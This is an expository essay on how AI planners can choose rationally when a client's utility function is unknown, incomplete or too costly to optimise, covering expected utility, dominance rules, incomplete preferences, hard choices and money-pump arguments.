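# Rational Choice Without a Given Utility Function: How AI Planners Can Decide When the Objective Is Unknown, Incomplete or Still to Come

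## What a utility function does, and four ways a chooser can lack one

Decision theory studies how an agent, whether a person, a firm or a piece of software, should choose given what it believes and wants. When an agent is unsure what will follow from its options, the standard theory tells it to take the option with the highest expected utility. To do this, the agent needs a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected number. In real problems, unlike textbook ones, this function is often not given. A travel agent, for example, may not know what the client wants, or the client may not have made up her mind. She may find two trips impossible to rank, or there may be more itineraries than anyone could compare. Economists and philosophers have long asked how an agent can still choose rationally in such cases. The question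 has become a practical one for people who build AI planners, because these systems act for users who have never fully written down what they want.

### From preferences to numbers

The theory begins with comparisons between options. An agent prefers one option to another if it judges the first more desirable, and is indifferent between them if it judges them equally desirable. *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (Doyle, 1992) defines a rational choice as any option that the agent finds at least as good as every other. There may be several such options, or none, for instance when the agent's preferences are circular. The agent does not have to calculate anything to choose rationally. A traveller who copies a like-minded and better-informed companion chooses rationally as long as the companion does.

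If an agent can rank all of a finite set of options, we can number them so that better options get higher numbers and tied options get the same number. Economists call this ordinal utility, and it carries no information beyond the order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses a small example to show why that is too little for choice under uncertainty. One coin toss leads to outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another to outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. But the 5 only marks the best of the four outcomes, and a 10 would do that equally well. Replacing the 5 with a 10 raises the second toss's average to 5, which makes it look better even though the agent's ranking of the outcomes hasn't changed. Averages of ordinal utilities therefore can't determine which toss the agent should choose.

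The agent needs a measure of how much better one outcome is than another. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to get one from preferences alone, by asking about lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose someone likes Amsterdam least as a holiday, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. We offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she no longer cares which she gets. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, then Bangkok is at 0.75 on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. If she had been indifferent at a chance of 1/10, Bangkok would be at 0.1, hardly better than Amsterdam.

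The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₖu(oₖ)

If an option leads to an outcome worth 5 with probability 0.1 and an outcome worth 7 with probability 0.9, its expected utility is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.8.

Utility differs from money. Most people would rather have a million dollars than a coin toss between two million and nothing, though the two have the same average payout. In *Preferences and Utility*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a cautious agent prefers $300,000 in hand to an even chance of a million or nothing, but would take the gamble over $275,000. If a million has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, the gamble has utility 0.5. The sure sum with the same utility therefore lies between $275,000 and $300,000, well below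 the gamble's average payout of $500,000. Because the utility function already reflects this caution, the agent needs no separate allowance for risk.

### The four axioms and the theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the rule that a lottery should be valued at its average utility from four conditions on preferences between lotteries, now known as the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The usual defence, which *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* repeats, is that an agent has to act, and by acting it prefers one outcome over the other, at least implicitly. This works if a preference is only a disposition to choose. But most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. On that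 view the defence looks weak, because a person can pick something without having judged it at least as good as the alternative. For example, a person who has no view on whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty has made no obvious mistake. Many theorists therefore require only that the agent could fill any gaps in its preferences without breaking the other requirements.

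Transitivity means that if Bangkok is at least as good as Amsterdam, and Cardiff is at least as good as Bangkok, then Cardiff is at least as good as Amsterdam. The standard argument for it is the money pump, in which an agent whose preferences run in a circle accepts a series of swaps, pays for one of them, and ends up with what it started with but less money.

Continuity is the condition that if one outcome lies between a worse and a better one, some lottery over the worse and the better is exactly as good as the one in the middle. The holiday measurement relied on this. Many people resist the condition when the worse outcome is death, because they feel that no chance of dying is small enough to accept for ten dollars. Yet the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar note, even though doing so carries a small chance of death.

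Independence requires that an agent who prefers one lottery to another still prefers it after both have been mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who prefers an apple to a banana. She is offered two coins with the same chance of landing heads. One pays an apple on heads, the other pays a banana on heads, and both pay chocolate on tails. She should prefer the apple coin, whatever the chance of heads, because the chocolate is common to both.

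People break this last axiom regularly. The best-known case comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In one version, people first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble in which, out of 100 tickets, 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain sum. The second choice is the same except that the 66 tickets now pay nothing under either option, which leaves a 34% chance of $2,400 against a 33% chance of $2,500. Many of the same people now take the $2,500 gamble. No utility function fits both answers, because the first requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be larger than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller. Theorists still disagree about whether these people are irrational or the axiom is too strict.

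According to the theorem, an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on the outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This theorem is the formal basis for the principle of maximising expected utility, as *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) notes in discussing how to specify objectives for machines.

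The construction behind it generalizes the holiday measurement. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. Continuity implies that every outcome in between is as good as some lottery over the best and the worst, and the outcome's utility is the chance of the best in that lottery. Independence implies that the agent is indifferent to replacing each prize in a complicated lottery with its equivalent best-or-worst lottery. This leaves one overall chance of getting the best outcome, which equals the expected utility. For example, Bangkok is as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, so a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam is as good as a 3/8 chance of Cardiff, and its expected utility is 3/8.

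The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok has to be at 4, and the new function, which is four times the old one plus one, leads to the same choices. In general, multiplying a utility function by a positive number and adding a constant changes no preferences, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change how hot anything is. The function is unique only up to scale and zero point. Ratios of *differences* stay the same. On both scales the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. The statement "this trip has utility 4" means nothing by itself, and neither does a comparison between two people's numbers. Two travellers may share every preference over the three cities and all the lotteries between them, even though one would love to visit Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least.

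Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as in a casino. In 1954, Leonard Savage extended the approach to agents who must rely on their own beliefs, by deriving both probabilities and utilities from their preferences.

### Choices that come one after another

Planners usually make a sequence of choices, each of which changes what is possible next. The usual model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. The agent's total is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards counting for less. A delivery robot's state might be its position and battery charge, its actions "drive" and "recharge", and its rewards a positive number for every parcel delivered and a small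 negative one for every minute. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation the agent may reach. The agent compares policies by their expected totals, so the reward function has the same role in an MDP as a utility function has in a single choice.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a policy from rewards, relies heavily on this model. One of its founders, Richard Sutton, proposed that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when this "reward hypothesis" holds. The four axioms, applied to whole histories of what the agent sees and does, are enough for a utility function over histories, but a reward that depends only on the latest step requires a fifth axiom. It says that every step has a discount factor between 0 and 1, and that putting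 the step in front of two different futures multiplies the gap in desirability between them by that factor. The utility of a history is then the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest.

Some simple goals can't be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Suppose a machine passes through two rooms and its designer wants it to press a different button in each, in either order. Whether the red button is right in the second room depends on what the machine pressed in the first, so a reward based only on the current room and button can't express the goal. The designer can fix this by including the earlier press in the state.

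A planner that acts for someone else can have a utility function of its own and still lack that person's. Doyle warned that an artificial agent's preferences may differ from those of its user and its designer, whether by error, on purpose or because the agent modifies its own preferences with experience. People usually state a goal ("get me to Lisbon by Friday") or mark some behaviours as acceptable, and seldom supply a utility function. Doyle objected that goals do not give the relative merits of the different ways of meeting them. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) treats such instructions as incomplete specifications of preferences, which one can usually complete in more than one way. A *candidate* utility function is one that is consistent with everything the agent knows about the preferences it should serve, and an ordinary instruction leaves many candidates.

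### Four ways to be without a function

A woman leaves a restaurant table to take a phone call and asks a friend to order for her. She has settled tastes and could rank every dish on the menu, but the friend does not know her ranking. The utility function exists, so the remedy is for the chooser to learn it, by messaging her or remembering what she ordered last time.

A first-year student has to pick her courses before she has decided between medicine and engineering. Asking her again which career she prefers will not help, because she has no settled preference yet. Her utility function will be fixed later, perhaps after a summer in a hospital, but what she does now affects how well she can pursue it then. She can prepare by taking chemistry and mathematics, which leave her well placed for either career.

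A man has two job offers, one in the town where his parents are growing old and one abroad, in the work he trained for. He prefers neither, but he is not indifferent. If he were, an extra hundred pounds a year for one job would decide the matter, and it does not. Preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked in this way are incomplete, and the unranked options are incomparable. No single utility function can represent such preferences. A reward function would misdescribe them too because, as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, rewards can encode only goals that leave nothing incomparable. Learning more about his own mind may not complete the man's preferences, so he needs a rule that can discard bad options without ranking the rest.

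A courier with twenty parcels has a clear objective, the shortest round. But she could make the stops in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 77 years. Good algorithms are quick for twenty stops, but for larger and messier problems, finding the best option can easily take more effort than the option is worth. Herbert Simon made the general point in the 1950s, and Doyle credits him with the term "bounded rationality" for the kind of rationality that a limited agent can achieve. The courier needs a way to save effort, such as a rule that lets her stop searching once she finds a round that is good enough.

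It matters which of these cases a planner faces, and it can be hard to tell. A user who shrugs when a system asks what she wants may be bad at describing a definite preference, may not have formed one yet, or may find the options incomparable. Bowling and colleagues mention an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If the passengers have a definite view of how much risk they would accept to save a minute, the designer's task is to find it. If they have no such view, a survey that forces them to give a number will produce one that is an artefact of the survey.

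How often the second diagnosis is right depends partly on what a utility function is. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, the philosopher Wedgwood distinguishes two views. On the first, a utility function only redescribes a ranking, and a ranking with gaps has no unique function behind it. On the second, the strength of a preference is a real fact about a person's mind, which comparisons between options only help to reveal. The man with the two job offers could then have a utility function even though he fails to rank them, but the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem could not establish that he does. Wedgwood himself argues that rational preferences need not be complete. It seems safer for a planner's designer to assume that both kinds of user exist.

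### The four-plan example

One small case is enough to show where maximisation stops giving guidance. An assistant, human or software, has to book a trip for a client. The assistant knows that the client cares either only about speed or only about cost, but not which. If she cares about speed, her utility function is u1. If she cares about cost, it is u2. There are four plans:

| Plan | Utility if only speed matters (u1) | Utility if only cost matters (u2) |
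|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 5 |

Plan A might be a direct flight, plan B a night coach, and plans C and D two trains. The numbers are expected utilities, so they already account for delays and cancellations. The only remaining uncertainty is about the client.

Once the assistant knows the right function, the choice is easy. Under u1 the order from best to worst is A, C, D, B, so it books A. Under u2 the order is B, C, D, A, so it books B. Until then, it can't apply the rule "maximise expected utility", because the two candidate functions disagree and the rule doesn't specify which to use. Guessing is risky because a client who turns out to care about cost gets 0 from the flight, the lowest number in her column. Plan C, which many people would book without much thought, is not the best plan under either function, so an assistant who waits to learn the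 function and then maximises will never choose it.

The assistant may be right to put a probability on each function and average, but the table doesn't contain enough information to do so. The assistant also needs the probabilities and a reason to think that 10 points of u1 are worth as much as 10 points of u2. The theorem does not provide that reason.

The same table fits the other situations with small changes to the story. Suppose the client's employer will decide on Friday whether to pay for the trip. She will care only about speed if it pays and only about cost if it doesn't, but the assistant has to choose what to reserve on Wednesday. Or suppose she cares about both speed and cost but has no rate for trading one against the other. Then u1 and u2 are two standpoints from which she sees the plans, neither is her utility function, and A and B are incomparable for her. Or suppose she cares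 only about speed, and says so, but there are forty thousand itineraries instead of four and the assistant has ten minutes.

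## Ranking options with only partial knowledge of the utility function

An assistant who knows only that the client's utility function is either u1 or u2 can rule out plan D, because plan C scores 6 to D's 5 whether the client cares only about speed or only about cost. D is *dominated*, which means that another option beats it under every candidate utility function. The assistant can reject D without assigning probabilities to the two candidates or assuming that a point of speed is worth as much as a point of cost. If we multiplied every number in the cost column by a hundred, C would still beat D in both columns.

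Dominance eliminates no other plans. No plan is faster than A or costs less than B, while C costs less than A and is faster than B. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) uses a slightly stronger test, which also discards an option if another is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. The two tests differ only when there are ties, and the stronger one also keeps A, B and C.

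### Lotteries over money

With two candidate functions, the assistant can check both columns. When the outcomes are sums of money, it can run the same check on infinitely many functions at once. Suppose it knows only that the client prefers more money to less, so every increasing function is a candidate. She can have one of three vouchers, each of which pays one of two amounts with equal chances. X pays £20 or £40, Y pays £10 or £40, and Z pays nothing or £60.

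X has *first-order stochastic dominance* over Y if, for every amount t, X is at least as likely as Y to pay t or more:

P(X ≥ t) ≥ P(Y ≥ t) for every t

This holds because X is certain to pay at least £20, while Y has only an even chance of doing so, and Y is no more likely than X to reach any other amount. The condition is enough because a rising utility function is like a staircase. A voucher's expected utility is the utility of the lowest amount plus the sum of each step's height multiplied by the chance of reaching that step. A voucher with at least as good a chance of reaching every step can't have the lower expected utility, however high the steps are.

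X and Z fail the test in both directions, since X is likelier to pay at least £20 and Z is likelier to pay at least £50. But suppose the assistant also knows that the client dislikes risk, so that each extra pound adds less utility than the one before. *Second-order stochastic dominance* then requires X to have at least as high an average as Z when we ignore every pound above some cap t, wherever we put the cap:

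E[min(X, t)] ≥ E[min(Z, t)] for every t

With a cap of £40, X averages £30 and Z averages £20. With a cap of £50, the averages are £30 and £25, and with a cap of £60 or more, both are £30. X's average is never lower than Z's, so no risk-averse client would prefer Z. The test works because we can build any risk-averse client's utility function by adding up functions that rise to a cap and then stay flat.

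Y and Z are still unranked. A client whose utility is the square root of the amount prefers Y, which gives her an expected utility of about 4.7, against 3.9 for Z. A client who barely minds risk prefers Z, which pays £5 more on average. To rank the two, the assistant would have to learn *how much* its client dislikes risk. Economists use many other orders of this kind to compare the riskiness of lotteries. Maccheroni (2004), in *Yaari's Dual Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, derived a large class of them by dropping completeness from a rival to expected utility theory.

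### Preferences with gaps

So far the client had a utility function that the assistant did not know. The same mathematics also describes a client who has no single utility function because her preferences are incomplete. Von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted that everyone can compare every pair of options, an assumption called completeness. Aumann (1962) found it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint" and developed a version of their theory without it in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*.

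The modern form, due to Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok in 2004, replaces the single utility function with a set U. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, state it as follows. Let lottery x give the outcomes o₁, …, oₖ the probabilities p₁, …, pₖ, and let y give them q₁, …, qₖ. Then x is at least as good as y exactly when

p₁u(o₁) + … + pₖu(oₖ) ≥ q₁u(o₁) + … + qₖu(oₖ) for every u in U

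If two functions in the set rank a pair of lotteries in opposite orders, the agent leaves the pair unranked. With only one function in the set, this reduces to ordinary expected utility. A client with the set {u1, u2} prefers C to D but can't rank A, B and C against one another.

Preferences have this form only if they are transitive, satisfy independence and are continuous in the following sense: if every mixture of x and y is better than z, however small the share of x, then y itself is at least as good as z. The mathematics is delicate, and Aumann (1964), in a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, withdrew one of his theorems as originally stated. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) showed that the three conditions guarantee a suitable set of functions when the space of lotteries has countably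 many dimensions, but not in general. The conditions are therefore sufficient for a planner with a finite list of possible outcomes.

Different sets of utility functions can represent the same preferences. Suppose we add ½u1 + ½u2, which gives speed and cost equal weight. If one plan scores at least as high as another on both u1 and u2, it also does so on the new function, so adding it changes no comparison between plans. The same is true of every other weighted average. The set {u1, u2} therefore represents the same preferences as the set of all weighted averages of u1 and u2, although, as we will see, a decision rule may choose different plans depending on which set we use.

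A planner that serves several people has to combine several sets of utility functions, one from each person. Kurata and Nakamura propose that if some people think policy A better than policy B and the rest can't compare them, the planner shouldn't judge B at least as good as A, since nobody in the group does. Under a mild condition, this principle holds exactly when the planner's own set contains, for every way of picking one function from each person's set, some weighted sum of those functions. So the planner can't resolve a group's indecision by discarding a function that everyone considers plausible.

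### Telling a gap from a tie

A client who has no preference between A and B may find them equally good or incomparable. The standard way to tell these apart is the small-improvement test, as with the extra hundred pounds for one of the two job offers. If she found A and B equally good and preferred an improved plan, A+, to A, then by transitivity she would also have to prefer A+ to B.

In the four-plan example, let A+ score 11 for speed and 1 for cost. It beats A on both, but against B it wins 11 to 0 on speed and loses 1 to 10 on cost, so a client with the set {u1, u2} remains undecided. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) applies the test to Jean-Paul Sartre's case of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. A slightly better chance of being useful in the war would not have settled his choice.

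The test can rule out that the client values the options equally, but not that she prefers one and is unsure which, because a small improvement may fail to settle her choice in that case too. Some philosophers think all apparent incomparability is this kind of uncertainty. Wang disagrees, arguing that Sartre's student could have known exactly what each choice would lead to and still not have known how to weigh one against the other.

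### Which of the remaining options are permissible?

After eliminating dominated options, the agent must still choose among those that remain. One rule, called *maximality* in the literature on imprecise probabilities, permits any undominated option. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended a stricter rule, *E-admissibility*, which permits an option only if some function in the set ranks it at least as high as every available alternative. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains that the two rules differ in the order of their quantifiers. Under maximality, the function that ranks an option at least as high as a rival can differ from rival to rival, while E-admissibility requires the same function for all of them. Ties aside, every E-admissible option is therefore also maximal, but a maximal option may not be E-admissible.

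Whether plan C is permissible depends on the decision rule and the set of utility functions. Maximality permits it. If the set is just {u1, u2}, E-admissibility forbids it, because A is best under u1 and B under u2. If the set also includes all weighted mixtures of u1 and u2, E-admissibility permits C. With weight w on speed, A is worth 10w, B is worth 10(1 − w) and C is worth 6, so C is best when w is between 0.4 and 0.6. These limits depend on the scales. Doubling every number in the cost column would move them to about 0.57 and 0.75, but C would still be best for some weights.

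This seems awkward for E-admissibility, since the two sets represent the same preferences. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) makes the underlying point that Levi's rule picks out a set of options directly rather than producing an incomplete ranking of them. A designer who uses the rule has to decide whether the mixtures are real candidates for the client's utility function. If the client cares about both speed and cost but has no rate for trading them, each mixture is a trade-off she could reasonably settle on, so it belongs in the set. If she cares about only one of them and the assistant doesn't know which, no mixture is her utility function. The rule would then forbid C, even though a cautious assistant might have good reason to book it. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) raises a similar worry that Levi's approach may not be cautious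 enough in some situations.

The case for E-admissibility is strongest where the set does include mixtures. Troffaes gives an example with a coin that lands heads with a probability somewhere between 28% and 70%. The uncertainty here is about the world rather than the client, but the mathematics is the same. One bet pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, a second pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a third option pays 2.35 either way. The first bet is better than the sure payment if the chance of heads is below about 41%, and the second is better if it is above 35%. Maximality permits the sure payment because neither bet is better than it across the whole range. E-admissibility rules it out because at least one of the bets is better at every probability in the range.

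Suppose the agent can draw lots, and takes the tails bet with probability 1/5 and the mixed bet with probability 4/5. It then expects 2.4 on either heads or tails, so the sure payment is dominated after all. More generally, if the set includes all mixtures and the agent may randomise between its options, the two rules permit the same choices, again leaving ties aside. The convexity axiom requires, roughly, that adding such lotteries to the menu never makes a permissible option impermissible. Maximality violates this axiom in the coin example, and *Lexicographic choice functions* (2017) drops the axiom partly because it is hard to reconcile with maximality.

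In *Archimedean Choice Functions*, De Bock (2020) found a set of axioms for each rule that only that rule satisfies, so neither is ad hoc. In *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, Weirich (2021) sides with Levi. On his account, an agent has a set of pairs, each containing a probability assignment and a utility assignment, and may do anything that maximises expected utility under at least one pair. His opening example is a graduate who can't say precisely how attractive a doctor's life would be to her. Weirich argues that reflection can't make up for a lack of experience, so her utilities may stay imprecise however hard she thinks. He sees no justification for a stricter rule, so if her utilities allow both medical school and a job, she may rationally choose either.

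I find no decisive argument between the rules that applies to every planner.

Maximality suits a planner that can't tell whether mixtures of the candidate utility functions belong in the set, because the rule only compares options in pairs. E-admissibility suits a planner whose client has a range of acceptable trade-offs, and it takes little extra computation. The planner finds the undominated options and then, as *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* suggests, solves a linear program for each. Both rules permit fewer options as the set shrinks, so the planner gets more guidance as it learns more.

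### Goals as partial preferences

Most users of a planner state goals, and a goal can be read as a small piece of a utility function. The simplest reading assigns one utility to every outcome that meets the goal and a lower one to every other outcome. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, object that this leaves out most of what agents care about. A hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas also cares how long it takes to get them and whether it slips on a peel, so some outcomes with bananas are worse for it than some without.

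They propose instead that a goal is something the agent prefers to its opposite, *other things being equal*. They describe each outcome by a list of attributes. A condition is a goal if, whatever values the other attributes are fixed at, the outcome in which it holds is at least as good as the outcome in which it doesn't. Their example has three attributes: whether I am wearing a raincoat, whether I am out in the rain, and whether my dog has fleas. Staying out of the rain is a goal, and so is having a dog without fleas. Neither wearing a raincoat nor going without one is a goal, because which is better depends on whether I am out in the rain, so being dry would be a better statement of what I want.

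Suppose a client wants to arrive by Friday and to spend less than £200. If everything else is equal, a trip that meets both goals is at least as good as one that meets only one, and a trip that meets one is at least as good as one that meets neither. The goals don't rank a punctual, expensive trip against a late, cheap one, or rank two punctual, cheap trips that differ in comfort. Wellman and Doyle prove that, when every combination of attributes is possible, this partial ranking contains exactly the comparisons on which all complete rankings consistent with the goals agree. This is another case of dominance, with the goals determining which complete rankings are candidates. For plans with uncertain results, they use stochastic dominance.

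On this reading, two things can be desirable together even when one of them is not desirable alone, so the common planning shortcut of treating each as a goal in its own right can be a mistake. Even achieving a genuine goal needn't raise expected utility, because the action that achieves it may have bad side effects.

A planner with an incomplete utility function can instead maximise the probability that it meets its goal. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, show that this amounts to maximising expected utility only if the utility function has two values, one for success and one for failure. Of the 67 papers on planning algorithms that they surveyed from three conferences in the 1990s, 55 defined success this way. This definition misrepresents the preferences of a user who wants three library books but would be glad of two if the third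 is out. Haddawy and Hanks add deadlines, partial success and the cost of resources to the model, which produces a usable utility function but requires additional numbers that the goals alone don't supply.

### Can an optimiser recognise a hard choice?

Wang, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argues in a paper from a 2026 conference on fairness and accountability in computing that current AI agents can't recognise when options are incomparable. He calls this the Identification Problem and traces it to the two usual ways of pursuing several objectives at once.

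The first is to add up the objectives with weights. A driverless car's planning module typically combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use into a single cost, using weights that engineers tune in test scenarios. Like any single utility function, a weighted sum leaves no room for incomparability, and this part of the argument is sound. With a weight of 0.6 on speed, plans A and C are both worth 6, but any improvement to A, however small, breaks the tie. By the small-improvement test, the two plans are therefore equal rather than incomparable.

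The other method is to compute a Pareto front, the set of options that no alternative improves on in one respect without being worse in another. Wang's example is a study of liver allocation that simulated hundreds of policies on US data, discarded those that others beat on every count, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. He objects that being on the front doesn't make two options incomparable. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be on it if cake is one of the objectives, yet the choice between them is easy. Two baskets of fruit can also both be on it even though a shopper is exactly indifferent between them.

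These examples show that the front alone isn't enough, but not that optimisation is at fault. Aryal (2025) points out in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* that the Pareto ranking corresponds to a set of utility functions that includes every non-negative weighting of the objectives. The front would correctly identify incomparable options for someone who accepted every weighting. It fails in the cake example because no sane person accepts a weighting on which the cake wins. The remedy is to narrow the set of weights, as Wang's own proposal does.

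He suggests an ensemble of reward models that weight the objectives slightly differently, each standing for one permissible way to make the trade-off. If they all favour the same option, the agent prefers it. If they conflict, the agent treats the choice as hard. With three models that put weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on speed, the four plans score as follows:

| Plan | Weight 0.3 on speed | Weight 0.5 on speed | Weight 0.7 on speed |
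|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The top-ranked options under the three models are B, C and A respectively, so the ensemble flags the choice as hard. All three models rank C above D. The ensemble also passes the small-improvement test. If 1 is added to each of A's scores, the top option is still A under some models and B under others, while adding 5 puts A first under all three. This is the multi-utility representation with a finite set of functions, and the individual models can still optimise. Wang's claim that agents designed as optimisers can't identify hard choices therefore holds for agents with one objective function, but not for optimisers in general. He offers the ensemble as a concept and has not tested it.

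The difficult part is choosing the weights. With 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 instead, C is best or joint best in every model and the choice is no longer hard. The scores also don't show whether the models disagree because several trade-offs are permissible or because one is correct and the designer doesn't know which. Wang insists on this distinction and uses it to separate his proposal from robust optimisation, which assumes that there is a correct set of weights, but either system can produce the same scores. The designer has to make the distinction using knowledge of the client, and records of her choices may not be enough. If she went to Lisbon instead of Barcelona, she may have preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or formed a preference after long thought.

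Large language models are a harder case for Wang, because they readily describe a choice as hard and explain why. He replies that a model asked about Lisbon and Barcelona predicts text rather than weighing objectives of its own, and concedes that his argument about optimisation may therefore not apply to it directly. He also says that the studies he reviewed of how such models decide don't separate incomparability from equality or uncertainty. This gap in the evidence doesn't establish that the models lack the ability. Researchers could begin to fill it by running the small-improvement test on them, although a model that passed might still be uncertain, or be imitating people who find such choices hard.

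Wang argues that it matters whether a planner recognises hard choices. His best reason is that experts could agree on all the relevant values and also agree that no exact weighting of them is correct. A system with one set of weights would then misrepresent their view. He also argues that we would distrust an agent that found the choice facing Sartre's student easy. This argument seems weaker because, as he acknowledges, people have long relied on ordinary software that can't recognise hard choices either.

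Wang treats resolving a hard choice as a separate problem from recognising one. His Resolution Problem is whether an agent can form a preference it lacked by deliberating, as Sartre's student might have done by deciding what sort of person to be. Tossing a coin or switching off all but one model in the ensemble selects an option, but doesn't resolve the choice in his sense. He argues that no known system can revise its own objectives as people do, because even systems that modify their rewards do so under rules that humans set. He is also unsure whether we should want a system that could, because its objectives would be harder to track and some trade-offs may be for people to make.

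This second problem seems less serious for an assistant that acts for a client, because the missing preference is the client's and the assistant doesn't need to acquire one of its own. It can hand the decision back to her, as the philosopher Ruth Chang recommends for hard choices generally, or pick any permissible option. Wang thinks an arbitrary pick is fine for a holiday but often not for a choice like the student's, and that handing over control doesn't help a car that has to act within a second. Picking arbitrarily is also riskier in a series of choices, because an agent that swaps freely between incomparable plans can end up with one that is worse in every respect than the plan it started with.

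## Incomplete preferences over time: exploitation and deliberate gaps

Suppose the assistant in the four-plan example has reserved plan A, which scores 10 for speed and 0 for cost. A booking desk offers to exchange it for plan B, which scores 0 for speed and 10 for cost. The client can't rank the two, so the assistant may accept, and it does. The desk then offers to exchange B for A-, which is plan A with a fee and scores 9 and −1. The client can't rank these two either, so the assistant may accept again, and it does. The client ends up with A-, which is worse than A under both candidate functions, although she could have kept A for free.

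This is a money pump, like the one that exploits circular preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) requires that the victim of such a pump pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which offers were coming. In 1997, the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the version with A, B and A- as an argument against incomplete preferences. The pump can run for many rounds, because each new fee takes another point off both of A's scores and the plans stay incomparable until A's speed score has fallen to B's 0. An assistant that accepted every permitted swap would pay nine fees and could end up with a plan worth 1 and −9.

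### Are there coherence theorems?

Some writers on AI safety generalise from cases like this. They claim that, according to "coherence theorems", an agent must either act as if it maximised expected utility or be liable to choose a course of action that is worse than another available one. They expect advanced AI systems to avoid such mistakes and therefore to behave like expected utility maximisers. If that were right, a planner would lose the gaps in its preferences as it became more competent.

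Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that nobody has proved such a theorem. The von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage theorems take completeness as an axiom and don't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that an agent with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that together guarantee a loss, but this constrains the agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it shows that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible state a positive probability. However, it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

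Thornley is right about these theorems, but that doesn't settle whether incomplete preferences are harmful. The money pump might still show that they are, given suitable assumptions about how the agent responds to each offer. Those assumptions matter a great deal because Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms require the agent's preferences to be complete.

### How the assistant can avoid the loss

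The assistant could refuse either offer, keeping A or B, without going against any preference. An agent with circular preferences, by contrast, prefers what it gets at every step of its money pump. The assistant can therefore avoid the loss, but it won't necessarily do so. If it tossed a coin at each offer, it would end up with A- a quarter of the time.

The assistant could swap only for something strictly better, in which case it would keep A and never pay the fee. But suppose the desk will exchange B for A+, which scores 11 and 1. The assistant would miss the chance to get A+, which it prefers to A, because it would turn down B for not being better than A. John Wentworth once described an agent that refuses to trade in either direction as safe from exploitation. He withdrew this claim in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell, and argued that incomplete preferences do lead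 to dominated strategies. The A+ case supports only the narrower conclusion that an agent shouldn't judge each swap in isolation.

Thornley's own rule takes past choices into account. The agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. When the assistant exchanges A for B, it turns down A. It must then refuse A-, which is worse than A in both columns, so it keeps B. If it refuses the first exchange, it ends up with A, so it can't end up with A- either way.

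This rule never requires the assistant to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the rule did require this. Then the assistant has turned down some option a, the rule now bars b because b is worse than a, and the only option left is c, which the assistant likes less than b. By transitivity c is also worse than a, so everything the assistant could get by turning down a was worse than a, and an assistant that looked ahead would not have turned a down.

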